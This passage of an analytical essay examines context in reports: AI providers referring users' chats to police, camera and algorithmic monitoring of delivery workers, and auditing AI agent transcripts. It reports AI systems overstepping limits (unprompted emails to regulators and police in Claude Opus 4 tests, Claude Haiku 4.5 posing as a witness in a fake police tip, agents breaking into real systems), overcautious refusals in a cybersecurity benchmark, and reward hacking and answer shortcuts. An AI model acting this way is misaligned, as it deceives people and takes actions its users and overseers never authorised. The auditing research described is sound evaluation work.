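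The case is the best argument against excessive caution about privacy. Reviewers saw the conversation eight months before the attack, and any privacy the ban preserved was worth very little compared with the lives lost. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited, found nothing they could act on and left, as the campus police did in the *Tarasoff* case. But they could at least have combined the chats with anything else they knew.

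In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University whose alleged attacker had discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT. Prosecutors demanded the company's policies on reporting "possible past, present, or future crime", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had shared information with the police on its own initiative. In California, a woman sued the company, claiming that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Her lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software flagged and closed his account in August 2025, and that a human reviewer reopened it the next day, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". OpenAI said it suspended the account in April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A judge then ordered the company to keep the account locked and provide copies of the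 man's chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

These cases support making more referrals, and the new threshold is a reason to include more context in each one. A message that names a victim, a weapon and a day can largely be understood on its own. When a user names none of these, the reviewer is relying on a pattern across many messages, and an officer who receives only the worst of them can't see the pattern or judge whether it is real. Looser criteria will also bring in more people who mean no harm, and officers could use the context to clear them.

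### Two months of messages without the replies

In May 2026, the FBI told police in Palm Beach County, Florida, about a user OpenAI had reported. Since March, the man had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would rape and murder his former girlfriend, and he had described a plan to wait by her car after volleyball practice and shoot her. Police arrested him in May.

OpenAI had sent about two months of messages, so the officers weren't relying on a single evening's messages. But the logs contained none of ChatGPT's responses to the user, according to a Palm Beach Post report that Berrien cites in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. The deputy who reviewed the logs saw rehearsal and planning in them rather than vague outbursts.

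The missing replies could have changed that reading in either direction. The man's messages would look less like a plan of his own if the chatbot had been playing a part in a story or had kept asking what would happen next, and worse if it had repeatedly told him to stop and get help. In another Florida case, a double murder, a warning from ChatGPT makes the suspect's next question much harder to explain as innocent. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* reports that, according to an affidavit, he had asked ChatGPT what happens to a person put in a rubbish bag and thrown in a dumpster. ChatGPT answered that this sounded dangerous, and he asked, "How would they find out".

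In the Palm Beach case, the police had evidence besides the chats. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that detectives matched anonymous harassing messages the woman had saved with the chat logs and with details unique to the man. He had also told ChatGPT about threats he had texted her, which the police could check against her phone. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years of probation.

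His lawyer called it a mental health episode and said that he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he had bought weapons. ChatGPT's replies couldn't have shown whether he had, because they were based only on what he typed. They would probably have made little difference to the outcome. The chatbot's replies might have mattered more in the Brazilian case, where police also received one side of the conversation and the farmer spent weeks in custody without charge.

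Privacy is a weak reason for leaving out the chatbot's replies, since the user's own messages are usually the most sensitive part. Leaving out the replies also spares OpenAI questions about how its chatbot behaved, which are serious in a state that is investigating the company over ChatGPT's answers to another user. There is no evidence that this was OpenAI's motive, but a company that could be harmed by releasing the full conversation shouldn't be the only one to decide whether the police see the replies.

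### Two messages to Claude

In the second Florida case, a woman in Bonita Springs had an ongoing conversation with Claude, and the arrest report quotes two of her messages (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*). At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, she allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day.

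Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that Anthropic's software flagged a Florida woman's messages and its staff judged the threat credible. This account comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident, and she faces a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. A Tom's Hardware headline, linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), describes this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

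An arrest report is itself an excerpt, so Anthropic may have sent much more than two messages. Those two alone don't show what happened in the twenty hours between them. She may have calmed down and apologised, or asked when the deputies changed shifts. The report was still clearly worth making. A threat against a named building, followed by mention of a new gun, would worry most people whatever came in between, and the police could quickly check whether the gun existed.

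The charge depends more on context than the visit did. The sheriff said that the woman told officers she used Claude as a "diary". Florida's law on written threats covers threats that a person sends or posts where somebody else may see them, and a court may have to decide whether a private chat with a machine qualifies. The US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must also show the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take the words as a threat. Someone who thought nobody would read her words could argue that she was not reckless. Months of diary-like entries would support that argument, though messages showing she knew staff could read her chats would weaken it.

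### The father whose photographs Google reported

A company's report can send the police after an innocent person even when a human has checked it. Kashmir Hill described the best-known example in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (New York Times, August 2022). In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his small son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, so he took some with his phone, which copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

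Google's software flagged the photographs as possible child abuse, and the company closed the father's account and reported him. He appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google refused to restore the account. A company official later told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. They were looking for context in the images, which did not show that a nurse had requested them.

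The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in the father's Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact the father but couldn't, because Google had shut down the father's email and phone service. The father learned of the investigation from a letter in December. Google still didn't give him his account back.

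Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite this case. The warrant worked as supporters of minimal disclosure expect: a judge approved it and a sensible detective reviewed the results. But it gave the police access to the man's entire digital life, when one message from the doctor's office would have answered the question. He lost more privacy than he would have if the initial report had been slightly fuller. He could also have supplied the decisive fact in a minute if anyone had asked him before filing the report. Companies can't safely warn a man who may be planning a murder, but asking a parent about photographs already taken carries less risk, at least when nothing else suggests that the child is in danger.

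### Models that report on their own initiative

In the cases so far, software flagged a conversation and the company's employees reportedly decided to call the police, so headlines about ChatGPT or Claude reporting a user are misleading. An AI agent with access to email could make a report without asking anyone. It would select the evidence, write the summary and send it without a reviewer reading the record first.

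Anthropic found in 2025 that its models would sometimes contact the police about wrongdoing. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's behaviour in tests, describes scenarios in which a user was doing something seriously wrong, and the model had access to a command line and instructions to act boldly or take the initiative. The model often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one example, it was working for an invented drug company, concluded that managers were falsifying clinical-trial data and wrote to American regulators. Anthropic warned that such reports could be mistaken if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

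*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested models from several developers in a range of staged workplaces, where agents came across signs of misconduct while doing ordinary tasks. It measured how often an agent told someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without its user's instruction or knowledge. Rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

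So whether a model reports an employer may depend on a sentence in its instructions or on how much other work it has, as well as on what the employer did. The tests also measure willingness to report more than accuracy. Their designers planted the misconduct, so an agent that reported it was usually right. In a real company, an agent might find a spreadsheet with forty patients missing from a drug trial and no explanation. The patients may have withdrawn their consent, and the form that records this may be in a folder the agent can't open. If the agent emailed a regulator, it could describe the spreadsheet accurately and still accuse an honest researcher of fraud.

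In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why. It tells Claude to treat reporting severe wrongdoing without permission as basically ruled out for now. The company accepts that such reporting could be right in principle once other options have run out, but it thinks that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object or refuse to go on with the work. The constitution also points out that Claude often can't see the wider situation, check what it has been told or take time to consult a colleague, and that someone may be deceiving it on purpose.

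OpenAI took a similar position in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Models were to pursue only goals that follow from their legitimate instructions, and the document listed whistleblowing among the goals they shouldn't adopt as their own. This position depends less on how well the model judges than on who has the authority to decide. If models became much better at judging evidence, that would weaken Anthropic's main reason but not OpenAI's.

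Anthropic acknowledges that both rules have a drawback. A human accountant who discovered that a company was selling dangerous medicine might feel obliged to report it, and an agent that only declines to help leaves the patients at risk. This is the same argument as in the Tumbler Ridge case, except that the model takes the place of the reviewer. It is weaker here because the agent can raise the matter with its user or with someone its instructions authorise it to contact, and a person who can open the other folder can then decide what to do. This doesn't work if the only people the agent can reach are the ones committing the fraud.

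Models may not follow the rules set for them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model posed as someone with information about a homicide, according to Viviani (2026), in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

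The tip was a clear commission error, and fuller disclosure of a real record wouldn't have prevented it. Nor was the model moved by conscience to report a crime it had seen. But the case does show how hard a model's report can be for the recipient to check. Nothing identified the sender as software, so an officer who tried to check the story would have looked for a witness who didn't exist. The police site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic took two months to detect and report what had happened, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

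## The view that workers should see the record and answer before a report counts

Many unions, some data-protection authorities and some courts think employers should have to show a worker the record behind a report and hear the worker's answer before using the report to cut the worker's pay or dismiss them. Police who receive a threat may have only hours to act, but an employer who learns that a driver followed another car too closely can usually wait a few days and ask the driver what happened. The requirement resembles the courtroom right to complete a statement, except that the worker speaks before the decision.

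### Ten seconds from a delivery van

Amazon started installing AI cameras in American delivery vans in 2021. Drivers still work in front of them, according to the opinion article *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026). Many of these drivers work for contractors, so a report can reach both the contractor and Amazon.

The Netradyne camera has four lenses that cover the road, the driver and the sides of the van. Fortune (2023) reported that it records all the time and flags 16 kinds of safety violation, including speeding, hard braking and distracted driving. Amazon's *Camera Technology Notice* tells drivers that the device may upload footage when it detects a possible incident, such as an unsafe following distance. The device records over footage it doesn't upload.

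Dashcam clip lengths vary by product. SureCam makes 15-second clips. Surfsight's *View video events from Video Events* describes a dashcam that uploads the five seconds before and after an event, while the rest of the trip stays on a memory card in the vehicle. At 30 miles an hour, a van covers about 67 metres in five seconds, so this ten-second clip wouldn't show a sign closing the driver's lane that the van passed 150 metres before the event.

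If a car cuts in just ahead of the van, the gap becomes too short and the software flags the van's driver for following too closely. In a Motherboard report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Derek, a driver in Los Angeles, said this happened to him regularly. The data went to Amazon and helped determine his weekly evaluation and whether he got a bonus.

A clip that starts five seconds before the event would often show the other car cutting in, but the weekly score counts the event without recording who caused it. Another Los Angeles driver said his company had asked Amazon for the images behind such events and got no answer, according to Neowin's *Innocent Amazon delivery drivers losing pay over poor judgements*. These complaints date from the cameras' first year, and the software may since have become better at recognising a car that cuts in.

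People review some clips. Amazon's notice says that the company or its technology partners may look at footage of the cab to verify an alert, and that contractors may use camera data for employment purposes. Lytx, another camera company, had staff score each clip before the employer received it the next day, according to HERE Technologies (2017). But a reviewer who sees only the clip can't tell what happened before it. One patent in this field, *System and method for selective review of event data*, describes watching "non-essential pre-event data" as usually a waste of time, but a reviewer can't tell whether the data is essential without watching it.

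### The case for short clips

Amazon says the cameras are there to prevent accidents, and employers can argue that short clips are the less intrusive way to do that. *What is Netradyne?*, one carrier's guide for its drivers, promises no live feed and no audio. If a union wants the whole shift kept so that drivers can defend themselves, it is also asking for ten hours of video of each driver. Without audio, even that video would leave out a dispatcher telling the driver to hurry.

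Video has also cleared drivers. In January 2016 a Greyhound bus hit a barrier in San Jose, California, and early news reports blamed a drowsy driver. Automotive Fleet explains that investigators might well have agreed if the bus had carried no camera, because the driver had slept only five hours and commuted for another five. Lytx, which made the camera, says its footage disproved the theory. Vendors publicise their successes, but this case suggests that having no record can be worse for a worker than having a partial one.

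Footage can also settle a dispute against the worker. HR Leader reported that an Australian driver maintained an incident was an accident until a tribunal watched the dashcam video, and then "took full responsibility".

Some software is now designed to record the circumstances that might excuse an action as well as the action itself. FreightWaves describes a driver who braked hard because a woman had opened a car door into his lane. Netradyne's system noted the door but still logged a hard-braking event. The note helps the driver only if his manager reads it instead of just comparing event totals.

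### Activity scores and meeting summaries

Scores leave out more context than clips do. Rosenblum describes Amazon warehouse managers who monitor how fast workers pick and pack, and their "time off task". Unless someone records the reason, a worker who can't work for forty minutes because of a broken scanner has the same time off task as one who sleeps for forty minutes.

Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats courier in Canberra, lost his account in July 2025 because his share of positive ratings was below the required 85%. According to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*, 20 of his last 100 ratings before the first formal notice were negative, nine of them with no explanation. Only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating. If that was true of his own deliveries, those 100 ratings came from about 1,400 trips, and about 1.4% of the trips led to a thumbs-down.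 Some customers who gave no rating may also have been unhappy, but "80% satisfaction" still suggests a much worse courier than "20 complaints in 1,400 deliveries".

Managers may think AI summaries of meetings, calls and messages need less checking because they are easier to read. The software usually transcribes the conversation, assigns the words to speakers, and has a language model list decisions and tasks. Suppose Priya says, "I can send the contract by Friday if legal has cleared it." The summary might read, "Priya will send the contract by Friday." If she sees it that afternoon, she can correct it in a minute. If her manager first raises it at her annual review, she probably won't remember the condition, and if the company kept only the summary, nobody can check what she said.

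### An open door in Australia

Australia gives people who work through apps more of a right of reply than most countries do. Under its Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, a company that plans to close a worker's account must first give the worker reasons and time to answer. A human must consider the answer and make any further inquiries it reasonably calls for.

The Fair Work Commission's *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025) shows why such inquiries matter. In April 2025 Bandameeda, who delivered parcels through the Amazon Flex app, took an envelope to a house and found the front door open. He called out, and a man inside answered with something like "yeah, drop it inside". Bandameeda took a few steps in, put the envelope on a glass table, photographed it and left. The customer, who was out, saw the photograph and complained that a driver had been in his house.

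The complaint and the photograph were both accurate, but neither included the invitation. Only Bandameeda or the man in the house could supply that information. The evidence came from a customer's call and the driver's own photograph, not from an AI monitor, but an AI-selected clip of the table would also have left out the invitation.

Amazon suspended him at 11.46 a.m. on 7 April and gave him 48 hours to respond. He replied within two hours. English is his second language, and he mostly apologised, without clearly saying that anyone had invited him in. He found it hard to explain himself in writing, so he also gave phone numbers for his wife and a friend, but nobody called them. At 8.56 the next morning, less than halfway through the 48 hours, Amazon sent its final notice. Less than two hours later he wrote that the man had told him to leave the package on the table. He asked to talk to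 somebody, but he was getting automatic replies.

Amazon told the commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, that Bandameeda's story had changed and that its rules forbade entering homes under any circumstances. The commissioner considered the rule reasonable in most situations but believed him. She wasn't satisfied that any human at Amazon had considered his reply, and ordered the company to restore his account and lost earnings. A phone call on the first day would probably have revealed that he had been invited in.

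A chance to reply is also of little use if the worker doesn't know what the allegations are. In May 2026 the commission found that Uber had told a driver too little about the allegations against him (Sadler, 2026, *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*). But details that let a driver answer a harassment complaint may also tell him who complained. The code lets companies suspend a worker immediately if the allegation is serious enough, which protects customers during the inquiry but costs the worker income.

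### What European law gives workers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains most of the parts of a right of reply, but it doesn't require them to come before a report counts. Workers can demand a copy of their personal data, including video of them, and the employer normally has a month to provide it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the copy may have to include extracts from documents, or whole documents, if the person needs the context to understand the data. Workers can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding their own statement.

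Article 22 of the regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it or the worker has consented, but the worker can then give his side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person click "approve", but some courts have not accepted this. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's removal of drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) covers an earlier order, which is weaker evidence because Uber hadn't appeared in court to defend itself. Italy's data-protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders had no proper way to contest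 automated decisions. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2024, partly for making it needlessly hard for drivers to get their data.

Article 22 doesn't help a driver whose manager watches a misleading clip, considers it honestly and dismisses him, because a human made the decision. The right to a copy doesn't oblige the employer to delay the dismissal until the copy arrives. A newer EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to decide whether to close an account and the worker to be given written reasons, but the worker's right to a review comes only after the decision.

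The EU's AI Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Employers will have to tell workers about these systems, assign competent people to oversee them and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. A log may show that a camera flagged a van at 2.14 p.m. without including the video. These duties start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

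### American rules on disputed reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which mainly governs credit reports and background checks, is the closest American law comes to a right of reply. An employer who plans to reject or dismiss someone because of such a report must first give the person a copy. The person can then dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete, and the company that produced the report generally has 30 days to investigate.

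The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, extended this reasoning to worker monitoring. Its *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024) stated that the act often covers scores about workers that employers get from outside companies. Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications Associated with the Use of Workplace Tracking* (2024) read it as covering both the sellers of tracking technology and the employers who use the results. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, pointed out that the act was traditionally understood to apply largely to background checks and credit reports.

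The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The act hasn't changed, so a driver can still argue in court that a vendor's safety score is a consumer report, but without the regulator's support. Footage from an employer's own cameras would often fall outside the act, which excludes a company's account of its own dealings with a person. When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate suspected misconduct, the worker is entitled only to a summary of the findings, and only after the employer has acted on them.

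Most American workers therefore depend on a union contract, company policy or local law. California requires ride-hailing companies to offer drivers an appeals process, and a drivers' group sued Uber in April 2026 for allegedly failing to provide one (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare Drivers United Sues Uber*).

### Whether a reply comes in time, and who hears it

SureCam's device holds 50 to 60 hours of continuous recording, which a van running ten hours a day fills in five or six working days. A driver who gets his score at the end of the week and asks about Monday's incident a few days later may find that only the clip remains. Surfsight's clips last 31 days, and an employer can take a month to answer a GDPR request. The employer should preserve the footage in the meantime, but the request has to reach somebody who can stop the camera from recording over it.

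The employer would solve much of this by saving several minutes of footage around each event as soon as it could count against the driver. To limit the surveillance, the employer could lock the extra footage so that only the driver can release it.

Workers also need to see the evidence for a decision, not just the reason. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows why the decision went against her but can't check the number. Indian gig workers may get even less, only a one-line "policy violation" banner with no evidence, according to *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026). The paper proposes that no deactivation notice should go out unless the worker can view the evidence and start an appeal on the same screen.

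The reviewer must also be free to accept the worker's answer. Uber Eats issued Ayyub's notice without any human involvement. Reviewers in the Philippines or India read his reply, but they could consider only five set matters, which didn't include his explanations about Canberra's traffic, parking and deliveries to apartment buildings. On appeal in April 2026, three members of the Fair Work Commission ruled that the code requires human judgement and ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him. Uber says that a real person evaluates every appeal and that drivers can upload videos and photographs, but that doesn't mean the person has the power to act on what they show.

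### How often appeals succeed

Published figures on how often drivers win their appeals differ widely. In New York, the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed nearly 350 surveys of drivers who had lost their Uber or Lyft accounts. Of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, 95% were still locked out (Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*). The Independent Drivers Guild, which helps run Uber's appeals panel and is partly funded by Uber, said it had won 90% of its cases the year before, getting more than 4,000 drivers reinstated.

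Both numbers could be roughly right. A rival drivers' group collected the surveys, and drivers who are still locked out have more reason to fill one in. The guild's cases may include many simple problems, such as an expired document, and its panel doesn't hear the most serious accusations.

In Canada, according to joint figures from Uber and the union UFCW Canada (Uber, 2026), the union had filed 5,128 cases since January 2022, and 1,159 workers, about 23%, had regained access. Some cases concerned account problems other than deactivation, so the rate for deactivations alone is probably somewhat higher. Bandameeda did better with the routine notices Amazon had sent him about missing or undelivered parcels, getting six of the 11 he answered overturned.

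Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the 120 that had ended, people who had obtained at least some of the evidence won far more often (101 of 109) than those who had obtained none (one of 11). Stewart warns that this almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, since lawyers prefer cases they can prove. The cases cover credit, housing and health care as well as work.

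These rates don't measure how many of the original reports were misleading, because a worker can lose a good appeal when the footage has gone, and a company can reinstate someone who was at fault. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026) found that Chicago's records don't separate mistaken deactivations from valid ones. Seattle requires platforms to report figures on deactivations, reinstatements and challenges, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025). Those reports could at least show how often workers there win, without relying on survey responses.

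## The view that auditors can rely on summaries tied to full transcripts

A driver who disputes a report can describe what the camera missed. An AI agent's answers to questions are often unreliable, but there is a transcript of its behaviour. The people who judge an agent work for its developer, a team that tests models or an outside auditor. Transcripts from tests contain little private information, so there is less reason to withhold them than to withhold a chatbot user's messages.

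Supporters of linked summaries accept that nobody will read every transcript in full, as long as anyone who doubts a statement can follow a link to the messages it is based on.

### Why nobody reads everything

A single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Transluce, a research lab that builds software for analysing such transcripts. A transcript of 300,000 tokens has roughly 225,000 words and would take about 15 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Much of it would be code and error messages.

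In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had come to attack another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. One person spending 15 hours on each transcript would need about ten years to get through them all. The researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

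Auditors traditionally check large records by reading a random sample. Their chance of finding a problem follows the same formula as the chance of at least one alarming message, except that q is now the share of transcripts in which a reviewer would notice a problem.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, assumed that human reviewers notice 80% of problems. On that assumption, reviewers who find no problems in about 75 transcripts can rule out a problem rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

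Random samples usually miss rare events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which a model had broken into real computer systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Auditors looking for rare events therefore need software to search every run and pick out what they should read.

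### From a claim to a message

Transluce's tool for this is called Docent. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query first selects 100 transcripts. A language model then reads each one separately and writes a sentence or two about any mistakes the agent made. Another query collects these summaries, and a second model sorts them into five to ten groups. The results tables can include links to the transcript behind each row. People can also label transcripts by hand and use the labels to measure how well the software judges.

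A summary's citations don't always lead directly to the transcript. Transluce warns that each step can cite only the material it received directly. In the example, the last step received only summaries, so it can't cite the messages behind them. An auditor who doubts a group called "deleted data without checking" has to open a summary first and then the transcript. The prompt also covers only mistakes, so if the model wrongly treats an authorised deletion as one, it has no instruction to look for the authorisation.

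Transluce advises users to ask only questions that the transcripts can answer, because language models are otherwise more likely to make something up. "Did the agent have permission?" is a risky question if the user gave permission by phone. Asking a model to compare two transcripts is also risky, because it will probably report a difference even if there isn't a real one.

Inspect Scout, an open-source library from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, lets users write scanners, which automatically detect patterns in transcripts. A scanner can be a simple text search or a question for a language model. If it uses a language model, Scout prompts the model for an explanation that cites numbered messages. The explanation might be that an agent refused a task in message 3 but went on with it in message 7.

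Citations make invented details easier to catch. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, found that scanners sometimes report things that clearly aren't in the transcript, and that they do so less often when they have to cite the passage. A scanner that had to cite a message would have trouble inventing a knife in the novelist's conversation, but its summary could still leave out the novel.

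### Building and testing a scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide transcript analysis into seven steps: decide what the analysis is for, organise the transcripts, read some of them, narrow the question, write a scanner, check it against human judgement, and use the results. Their worked example is about agents that did unexpectedly badly in a cybersecurity test.

The researchers wanted to find out whether they could trust the test results. After removing incomplete runs, they read some low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had refused to carry out key steps, often calling them too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The researchers then narrowed the question to refusals and wrote a scanner that sorted transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. They gave it whole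 transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Early versions sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to explain the job more clearly in the prompt.

A researcher then labelled 400 samples by hand, and the scanner chose the same category, out of four, 99% of the time. Reviewing the results still exposed a gap in the definitions, which did not cover agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible. The researchers added this behaviour to the category of indirect refusals.

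Two measures matter most when checking a scanner. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the problem. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of transcripts with the problem that the scanner flags. Here is an invented scanner that looks for unauthorised deletions in 1,000 transcripts:

| | Unauthorised deletion | No unauthorised deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
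| Flagged | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is 16 out of 50, or 32%, and recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here about 0.46. Accuracy would be misleading because a scanner that never flagged anything would classify about 98% of the transcripts correctly, compared with about 96% for this one.

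An auditor who opens all 50 flagged transcripts will find the 34 false alarms but not the four agents whose misconduct went unflagged. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend also checking a sample of unflagged transcripts. This takes a lot of reading when misconduct is rare. A random sample of 100 of the 950 unflagged transcripts would have only about a 36% chance of including any of the four.

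Some of Dubois and colleagues' other advice could cause a scanner or a reader to miss context. They suggest splitting long transcripts into pieces, because language models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. They also say that reading about five turns on either side of a key moment can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. A window of that size cut off the novelist's explanation. But they also say that people should read some transcripts in full and that some patterns are visible only across a whole conversation. They say it is still an open question how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer.

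Checking a scanner also shows only how accurately it detects what it was built to detect. A scanner for deleted databases could have perfect precision and recall and still report an agent that deleted a test copy because its user had told it to.

### Facts that can reverse the verdict

Whether deleting that database was misconduct depends on facts that may be hundreds of messages away from the deletion:

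- The instructions may have made deletion the task ("clear out the old customer data") or ruled it out ("look, but don't change anything").
- The user may have given permission for the test copy but not for the live database, or may have had no authority to give permission for either.
- The prompt may have told the agent that everything it could reach was a copy. How far this excuses the agent depends on what it saw afterwards.
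- The user may have withdrawn permission halfway through. Or the agent may have noticed its own error, restored the data from a backup and told the user.

A window around the deletion can easily miss all four facts, and some may not be in the transcript at all. A company's rules about test databases, for example, may be in a document that the agent never opened. Dubois and colleagues advise giving a scanner such background separately.

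### Scanners that don't know the rules of the test

Mohl and colleagues' July 2026 study shows what happens when a scanner lacks that background. They wanted to find flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to measure what agents can do. If an agent passes by finding the answer in a file, its score misleads anyone who relies on it.

The researchers built scanners for four flaws and ran each scanner with two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They refined the scanners on one set of transcripts, then tested them unchanged on a second set by comparing the results with 742 human judgements. People and scanners scored each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affected the result), and a score of 2 or more counted as a flaw.

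| Flaw | Recall, GPT-5.4 | F1, GPT-5.4 | Recall, Sonnet 4.6 | F1, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 70% | 0.50 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 0.30 | 45% | 0.37 |
| Agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 0.74 | 44% | 0.54 |
| Broken tools | 74% | 0.27 | 17% | 0.14 |

GPT-5.4's figures imply a precision of about 17% for broken tools, so roughly five out of six of those flags were false. The estimates are rough because real flaws were rare. For example, GPT-5.4's true recall on broken tools could plausibly be from 42% to 100%.

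Many false flags came from missing context. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether agents can reproduce published research. It leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task, but the scanners flagged the missing packages as a fault. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, agents are supposed to look for information they weren't given, and the scanners flagged almost every transcript for improper access to answers. An auditor who passed on those flags would be accusing agents of misconduct for doing what the test required.

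The scanners also found real flaws, including some that reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent had to run three programs and read two labels off the final plot. It instead found the labels in the plotting code and answered without running anything. The scanner cited the messages in which the agent opened the file, so a reviewer could go straight to the evidence, as linked summaries should allow.

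The comparison with human judgement may make the scanners look more accurate than they are. Reviewers of the second set could see the scanners' answers while they graded, which may have influenced them. Dubois and colleagues recommend keeping those answers hidden. Reviewers may also have missed some of the flaws that the scanners missed.

Mohl and colleagues mention another study, which tested an automated benchmark auditor called BenchGuard. For one model, adding full transcripts raised recall from 83.3% to 91.7% on one benchmark. On another benchmark, where only summaries of the transcripts were available, adding the summaries didn't consistently help. The two benchmarks differed in other ways, so this only weakly suggests that summaries omit information an auditor needs.

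### When the auditor stages the test

Some automated auditing tools create the transcripts they judge. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released, an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the environment. The model under test responds, and a third model scores its behaviour.

In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested whether Petri's findings depend on the material available to the auditor model (*Audit tools of the trade*). They paired two auditor models with two target models and looked for three kinds of bad behaviour in coding tasks, including reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. They ran most combinations 20 times, and a panel of three models scored each run from 1 to 10.

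Some auditor models received a real open-source codebase as inspiration. With it, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs had low scores with or without it. Other auditor models received transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, and scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

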